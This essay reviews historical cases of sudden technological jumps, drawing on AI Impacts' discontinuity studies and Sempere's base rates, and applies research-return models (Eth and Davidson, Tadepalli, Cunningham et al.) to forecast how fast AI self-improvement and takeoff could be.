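Progress often slows when a method runs out of easy improvements or when funding falls. By 2004, Sanger sequencing and chip clock speeds had both become hard to improve. Expert systems stopped improving much despite faster hardware. Moon landings stopped when Apollo's funding ended, and fusion stalled after years of smaller American budgets.

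The exceptions mostly involve other customers or funders. Penicillin kept getting cheaper after the war because civilians bought it. Solar prices kept falling after Japan ended its subsidy because other countries were paying for panels by then. Sheehan synthesised penicillin twelve years after the US government withdrew its support, and neural networks advanced after DARPA's programme closed. The labour needed to build each Ford armoured car kept falling even as orders dropped.

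This generalisation is also hard to test, because once progress has slowed, an observer can always say that the method was exhausted. Sequencing costs plateaued after 2011, which looked like exhaustion until they dropped sharply in 2015.

### Famous programmes and forgotten ones

Ten of the fifteen cases made rapid progress or reached their goal. We cannot infer from this how often heavy spending works, because successful programmes are more likely to become famous. Suppose governments run 100 expensive programmes and 10 succeed. If historians write about all 10 successes but only 5 of the 90 failures, two thirds of the documented programmes will be successes, although the true success rate is 10%.

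Including the five failures above does not remove the bias, because they are famous too. Each had a public promise that people could later judge it by, and most produced something useful. A programme that spent its budget and closed without publicity would be much harder to find.

Selection can also mislead people about the causes of success. Apollo and the Manhattan Project both had a single clear goal, but forgotten failures may have had clear goals too. Comparisons within one programme are less prone to this problem. For example, Los Alamos had the same staff and funding for both of its plutonium designs, and only one worked.

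### How AI Impacts measured sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) systematically examines technological trends to find out how often progress jumps. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, though a summary by Katja Grace, a member of the group, also gives the number of trends as 37.

AI Impacts expresses each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new development takes it to 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at that rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump counts as 95 years. Under this method, a sudden return to the old trend after a century without progress does not count as a jump.

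A jump of at least 100 years counts as large. It also counts as robust if a researcher judges the earlier trend clear enough to make the new value surprising. The researchers usually treated past progress as linear or exponential, and they started a new trend line if progress had clearly sped up.

They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, from 63 events. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress, and a trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any year. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

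Some celebrated advances produced no robust jump. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend was just two years long. The best chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. Penicillin caused no abrupt drop in American syphilis deaths, whose steepest fall began slightly before the drug was widely available.

### Ten jumps worth more than a century

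The table lists the ten events by date. AI Impacts gives a cost only for nuclear weapons, so the last column is a rough classification based on each event's history.

| Event | Measure | Jump (years) | Role of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Heavy, by the state |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Heavy, private |
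| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ship | About 400 | Heavy, private |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Heavy, private |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Military, amount unclear |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Indirect, through wartime aircraft |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Heavy, with a new design theory |
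| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive force per kilogram | About 7,000 | Heavy, by the state |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Heavy, by the state |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | Little |

Seven of the ten cases needed a great deal of money, but in some of them it mainly bought a very large object. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures it remained the largest for about four decades. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The pyramids that followed Djoser's reached 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Spending can therefore produce a jump without starting a lasting period of faster progress.

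Money affected when the second transatlantic telegraph cable arrived more than how large an advance it was. The first cable failed after about a month, and a lack of backers caused most of the eight-year delay before the next working one. Cyrus Field, the businessman behind both, kept raising money and forming new companies, which may have brought the connection forward by years.

Two of the jumps came from counting only craft that could cross an ocean. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but they could not hold the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did so in a modified bomber, planes were already about four times as fast as the best liners, so years of progress appeared in the record at once. Missiles had a similar threshold, because an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Someone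 who had watched rockets improve could have predicted the jump.

### The bomb and the superconductor

Nuclear weapons and the superconductor of 1987 both followed surprising discoveries in physics, but their costs were very different. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance if it is cold enough. Until 1986, the highest known temperature for superconductivity had risen by only 0.41 degrees a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. The accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 degrees above absolute zero (30 kelvin).

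In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, working at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin. A year later American physicists reached 93 kelvin with a related material. At the old rate, the 58-degree gain would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so it put the record about 140 years ahead of the earlier trend. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

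A laboratory could mix, bake and test one of these superconducting ceramics without a national programme, whereas testing an atomic bomb first required huge plants to produce its fissile material. The need for heavy spending thus depended on the cost of making the first working example and had little to do with how surprising the physics was. Developing the superconductors into products, such as SPARC's magnets, took far longer.

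The prospect of a jump may also cause the spending. Grace suggests that governments may have spent heavily on nuclear weapons because they expected a large jump. If a technology will only work after an enormous outlay, there is little reason to spend a small amount on it every year. In that case, heavy spending and sudden progress would often occur together even if money had little effect on the size of the jump.

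The first bombs also began a period of faster progress. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best explosive of 1960 at 5 million times the power of TNT, about 1,100 times the figure for the first bombs. This pattern seems common. At least 15 of AI Impacts' trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

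Sustained effort may make jumps rarer. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hardest for ways to improve the measures they care about most, and so find many small improvements. Its data partly support this. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The three measures closest to overall value had none. But value is harder to measure than size, so the researchers could more easily have missed jumps in it. Grace leaves the question open.

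### How common are such jumps?

The 32% figure overstates how often technologies jump, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions from readers, social media questions and a bounty for good examples, and also searched for images of abrupt graphs. It then kept the cases it could find data for, and left about fifty suggestions unfinished or unexamined. AI Impacts acknowledges that this skewed its collection heavily towards large jumps.

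The forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that such a search cannot show how common jumps are, so he examined 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, including candles, condoms and radar. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He considered the jump big in 12 of the technologies, or 24%. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and so estimated that about 8% of technologies have a large and robust jump, which he rounded to 10%.

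AI Impacts had also studied seven of the technologies that Sempere considered likely to have had a big jump, and it had found large and robust jumps in three of them. Applying that share to his 12 big jumps gives about 5 out of 50, or 10%. This is close to his guess, though seven cases are too few to be conclusive.

Sempere also estimated how long a technology takes to make its first big jump. He excluded printing and counted from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, which suggests that a technology that jumps at all has roughly a 1% chance of doing so each year.

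His list is less biased than AI Impacts', but he based his judgements mostly on encyclopaedia entries, and some are doubtful. He counted petroleum because its use took off around 1850, which may show only that people switched to a better fuel. He also listed the improved transistor of 1959 as a possible big jump, yet the price of computation kept falling at much the same rate. Counting only jumps in performance, rather than in popularity, would probably give a lower figure.

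### Choosing the technology, the period and the measure

Critics of this kind of history object that anyone can find the pattern they want by choosing the right technology, period and measure. A sudden change looks smooth when plotted over a short enough period, and steady progress on a measure that only specialists follow can still surprise everyone else.

The cases give this objection plenty of support. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in force per kilogram but had no clear advantage in cost. Penicillin output rose 300-fold in two years, but syphilis deaths did not fall abruptly. AI Impacts measured the *Great Eastern* as a jump of about 400 years against an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years against a curve that fitted the earlier ships well and steepens towards a limit. Four of the ten largest events also concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so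 choosing other routes would have changed the list.

Some critics recommend studying the physics instead of past trends. In 1939, the energy released by fission was a much better guide to future bombs than a thousand years of data on explosives. But physics can also mislead. In 1985, both the trend and the accepted theory of superconductors suggested slow progress at best, and both were proved wrong within two years.

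Counts and percentages, such as AI Impacts' 32% and Sempere's 10%, are the most exposed to the objection because they depend on which cases are listed and how a jump is defined. Claims about what is possible are much safer, since one well-documented case is enough to support them. HIV research shows that decades of well-funded work can fail to produce a vaccine, and the superconductor shows that a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate can happen without a crash programme.

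Findings that hold on several measures are also fairly reliable. Sequencing costs, for example, fell exceptionally fast between 2007 and 2011, whether measured per unit of raw sequence or per genome. Explanations are more convincing when they rest on evidence other than the progress curve. For example, the US regulator's requirement for two months of safety data would have delayed Pfizer's vaccine however progress is measured.

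## What the cases imply for the speed of AI takeoff

The argument from past programmes to a fast takeoff has two steps. First, as AI becomes more useful, people put far more money and talent into improving it. Then AI systems take over the research, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. The historical cases bear directly on the first step because they include many surges of human effort. But no earlier technology took over the research needed to improve it. Even with chips, which helped engineers design later chips, people still did most of the research. The cases therefore provide only indirect evidence about the second step, mainly about how quickly problems get harder and which delays are hard to avoid.

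### What a surge of human effort can buy

In the research model, a one-off surge of the kind Bostrom expected produces a burst of progress that fades. If research input rises by a factor of S and stays there, the growth rate first rises by a factor of S^λ, then falls as the problem gets harder. The growth rate returns to its old level once performance has improved by a factor of S^r. A hundredfold surge gives a tenfold improvement by that point if r is 0.5, or a ten-thousandfold improvement if r is 2. After that, progress keeps slowing unless research input rises again.

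In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 6*, Grace accepted that more people would work on AI as it became more interesting. But she replied that effort on all sorts of projects rises all the time without the projects growing large enough to rival the rest of the world in supplying what they need to improve. The Manhattan Project and Apollo support her view. Both grew quickly and reached their goals, but neither set off progress that could continue without more outside effort. Her reply leaves open what would happen if the extra effort came from the technology itself.

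Grace also doubted two of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, that a human-level system could quickly read the internet and that its owners could buy more hardware. She thought developers would probably have already used both to reach human level. Her view has held up well. Companies trained language models on vast amounts of web text, using some of the largest computers ever built, long before the models could do much of a researcher's job.

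The surge in human effort may also be nearing its limit. Four companies plan capital spending this year equal to about 2.3% of US GDP, so another tenfold increase would take about 23%. They could still devote a larger share of that money to research, but a takeoff much faster than recent progress would probably have to come from the second step.

### Researchers who themselves speed up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that past progress is a poor guide because human researchers have always thought at about the same speed. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and the engineers who design them are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling, which takes two years, the engineers think twice as fast, so the second takes only one. The next doublings take six months, three months and so on, and the entire infinite series takes four years.

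Adding fishing out at the rate seen in chips makes little difference. Each doubling of transistor counts needed about 14% more effort than the one before, so each would take 57% as long as the last instead of 50%. The whole series of doublings would then take about 4.7 years. In reality, faster thinking would not speed up the construction of chip factories, and physical limits would stop the series long before infinity. But the example shows how progress could accelerate even as the problem got steadily harder, if the researchers improved as well.

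The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, replied that tools have long helped improve tools. *Superintelligence 6* recounts that he asked why the argument for an explosion did not apply to those cases too. His example was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who planned to use computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve itself.

Grace's example of Google's search engine helps explain why such feedback is usually weak. Suppose Google makes searching 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so it barely speeds up their work on the next improvement.

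The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the research the technology does. It does a little of the research in Hanson's examples and all of it in Yudkowsky's, and AI is in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of development to AI systems, but that no system can yet design and build its successor on its own.

### When acceleration sustains itself

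The research model gives a condition for Yudkowsky's kind of feedback. As before, the growth rate of performance A is

growth rate of A = δ R^λ ÷ A^β

Now suppose that AI does the research and that research input is proportional to its performance, so R = cA for some constant c. Substituting this gives

growth rate of A = δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but its growth rate falls. The table shows the three possibilities for λ = 0.6, assuming the first doubling of performance takes 12 months.

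| β | r | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Next three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | Multiplied by 1.23 | 9.7, 7.9 and 6.4 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | None | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | Multiplied by 0.66 | 18, 28 and 42 months |

With r at 2, the model produces infinitely many doublings in about 64 months. The pace also depends on the individual values of λ and β. If λ were 1 and β were 0.5, r would still be 2, but each doubling would multiply the growth rate by 1.41 instead of 1.23.

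The assumption that research input doubles whenever AI's performance doubles matters just as much. If each doubling of performance raised research input by only half a doubling, r would have to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate.

Historical estimates of r range from about 0.14 for corn yields to 5 for transistors. A technology's r can therefore be above or below 1, but these estimates cannot determine the value for AI.

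### Does falling research productivity rule it out?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that it probably does. One of his main reasons is fishing out, in which the easiest discoveries are made first and the remaining ones are harder to make. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He writes that replacing human researchers with machines cannot remove this difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself. Even a slow decline in research productivity would add up to a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

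But research input would grow over those rounds too. Productivity falls whenever β is above zero, but growth can still accelerate as long as β is below λ. Thorstad's argument shows that AI will face diminishing returns, but not that they will outweigh the growth in research input.

Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's use of history is more specific. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The model requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. To make this plausible, Bostrom supposed that capacity had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort, broadly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad points out that research effort on chips rose 18-fold.

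He is right about this, but the correction weakens the argument less than he claims. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit of performance, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured effort per percentage gain. The number of transistors added each year grew by a factor of roughly three million while effort grew by a factor of 18, so recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense fell by a factor of about 170,000. If research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, progress in chips would still have accelerated.

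Thorstad's better objection is that more transistors are not the same as more intelligence. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computation produced only linear gains in performance. This result also depends on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to propose a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the year after his paper, is one candidate, although Fithian's analysis suggests that its doublings are not equally difficult.

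He also warns against assuming that rapid growth will last. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead. Similarly, r could fall below the estimates from recent AI research as AI improves.

### Estimates of r for AI software

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers while the stock of hardware stayed fixed. A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration under these conditions, with no increase in the number of human researchers. Eth and Davidson drew several estimates of r from work by Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in research effort.

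According to Tadepalli, the follow-up model in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a central value of 1.2. The table compares these figures with Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency.

| Field or estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
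| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 | – |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | – |
| AI software, Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 |
| AI software with fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson | – | 0.5–2 |
| AI software, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| AI efficiency, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

The figures for logic problems and for algorithms in general deserve less weight. Most logic solvers do not use neural networks. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided an efficiency gain of 28% a year by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year, but many of those programmers and graduates never worked on improving algorithms.

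Eth and Davidson reached their range of 1 to 4 partly by judgement. They thought that allowing for improvements made after a model's main training might double r, and that counting new abilities as well as efficiency might double it again. They then reduced the range to 0.5 to 2 because all the data came from years when computation was growing, which let researchers run more and larger experiments. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if AI had already automated the research and people did not intervene.

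Progress could be fast even if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and λ is 1. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They consider this roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from better software and more hardware combined. With r at 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

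The length of an explosion would depend on how much further software could improve. Eth and Davidson compare AI training with human learning. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years. Training Grok 3 took about 400 times as many, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. The comparison is rough because estimates of the brain's computation are uncertain and because it leaves out evolution's role in shaping the brain before birth.

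### Tadepalli's two conditions

Using a single r assumes that any improvement in AI amounts to an equal increase in research effort. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computation.

Neither efficiency gains nor capability gains can sustain an explosion alone. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks with less and less computing power, but people still have to do the rest, and those tasks limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow.

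If AI labour were unlimited, the most research that people and AI could do together would be

human researchers ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is 0, no substitution is possible, and AI that can do 90% of the tasks speeds up research at most tenfold. Thorstad describes this bottleneck when he writes that speeding up nine-tenths of a process can make it at most ten times faster. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit for the same share of tasks is about 370-fold.

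The table shows his six inputs, with growth rates converted into yearly multiples. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and uses METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly that length grows.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 2.5-fold | 1.5–7.5 |
| Yearly growth in research staff | 2.4-fold | 1.9–3.2 |
| Yearly growth in the time horizon | 6.9-fold | 4.8–10.6 |
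| Share of horizon growth due to software | 46% | 31–71% |
| Remaining human work automated by each doubling of the horizon | 60% | 30–73% |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, the central value is 1.07. For capability, it is 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research would more than double the limit set by human-only tasks. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from these ranges:

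- Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, which count as explosions.
- Only the capability condition held in 37%.
- Only the efficiency condition held in 7%.
- Neither held in 7%.

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect weak and conflicting data. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency improvement produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

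An explosion in this model could also start slowly. If the lower of the two returns were 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%. The 49% therefore includes slow acceleration as well as the rapid change people usually mean by "explosion".

The capability estimate may be too high. Tadepalli inferred the mix of short and long research tasks from 96 tasks in METR's tests. Long tasks are expensive to time, so they may make up a smaller share of the tests than of real research. If each doubling of the horizon automated only 30% of the remaining work and σ were 0, the capability return would fall from 3.45 to about 0.5.

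The model also leaves out the computation that experiments need, since its computers only run AI researchers. This omission makes an explosion look more likely. Two others may make it look less likely. The model doesn't cover fully automated research, because people always keep some tasks. It also treats an AI that chose research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, although the AI's choices might improve all the others.

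### Is computation for experiments a bottleneck?

A laboratory that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still need computers to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments and other development work.

How much this matters depends on how easily more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if labour and computation are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as one becomes easier to replace with the other. The table shows what a thousandfold increase in research labour would achieve with the same amount of computation, if both started out equally important.

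| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research input |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2 | 270-fold |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of a model, and Tadepalli describes the resulting estimates as ranging from no substitution to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The data cover only four companies over one decade, and all four increased staff and computation together, so the data provide little information about what would happen if only one of the two grew.

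Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the bottleneck. Better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. AI researchers could check designs for errors before running them and end failing experiments early. They could also learn from smaller models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

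The Saturn V's engineers found a way to learn more from each test, whereas fusion researchers eventually needed a much larger machine. AI research would resemble fusion if researchers could no longer use small models to predict how large ones behave. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this risk and add that some past discoveries may have been easy only because growing computing power kept letting researchers explore new scales.

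Training time is a separate obstacle, because developers may have to train each new system for months before it can help with the next. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months.

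This works only if runs have no minimum length. If training and checking a new system always took at least a week, developers could complete no more than 52 generations a year, however good their algorithms became. Vaccine trials had a similar minimum because regulators wanted two months of safety data. For AI, the minimum would depend partly on how much testing people required before letting each system build the next.

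### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into three parts that researchers could measure. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

r × (rise in research effort per 1% rise in AI capability) × (rise in AI capability per 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency) > 1

with both rises measured in percent. The simpler condition, r > 1, assumes that the second and third factors multiply to 1. Two people could therefore agree on r and still disagree about an explosion because they expect better models to help research by different amounts.

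Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, to sustain acceleration, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual gain per point at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

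Even a 9% gain per point may be too high. At Epoch's recent pace of 14 points a year, research productivity would rise about 3.3-fold annually, but Anthropic reported in August that AI had not yet doubled the overall speed of its research. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the extra productivity goes into solving harder problems, though engineers may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Naam found a gap between benchmark results and daily work at the laboratories, which suggests that a higher benchmark score may add less to research than it seems to.

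Tadepalli's central estimates satisfy both of his conditions, whereas Cunningham and colleagues find the feedback too weak. Both could be right, because Tadepalli's conditions describe what eventually happens as AI takes over more of the research, while the comparison of 9% with 15% describes the feedback while people still do much of it. Feedback that is too weak today could become strong enough later even if the underlying returns to research don't change.

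It could also strengthen and then fade. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, the total computation falls by only about half. Further progress then depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary spurts are likely because they expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster. For the same reason, AI could improve rapidly at designing algorithms without improving as fast at other work, which would be a much narrower change than the takeoff Bostrom described.

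In a METR (2026) note, two researchers who co-wrote the paper call its numerical estimates very loose. They think the most uncertain part of the feedback is how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and they do not find the evidence for any possible bottleneck overwhelming. They therefore cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The 15% threshold also leaves out feedback through revenue. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computers, which help produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop already operates within AI companies, and it could push progress past the threshold even if software feedback alone were too weak. They expect it to work more slowly than software feedback, since companies have to obtain chips and build data centres before they can use the extra money for research.
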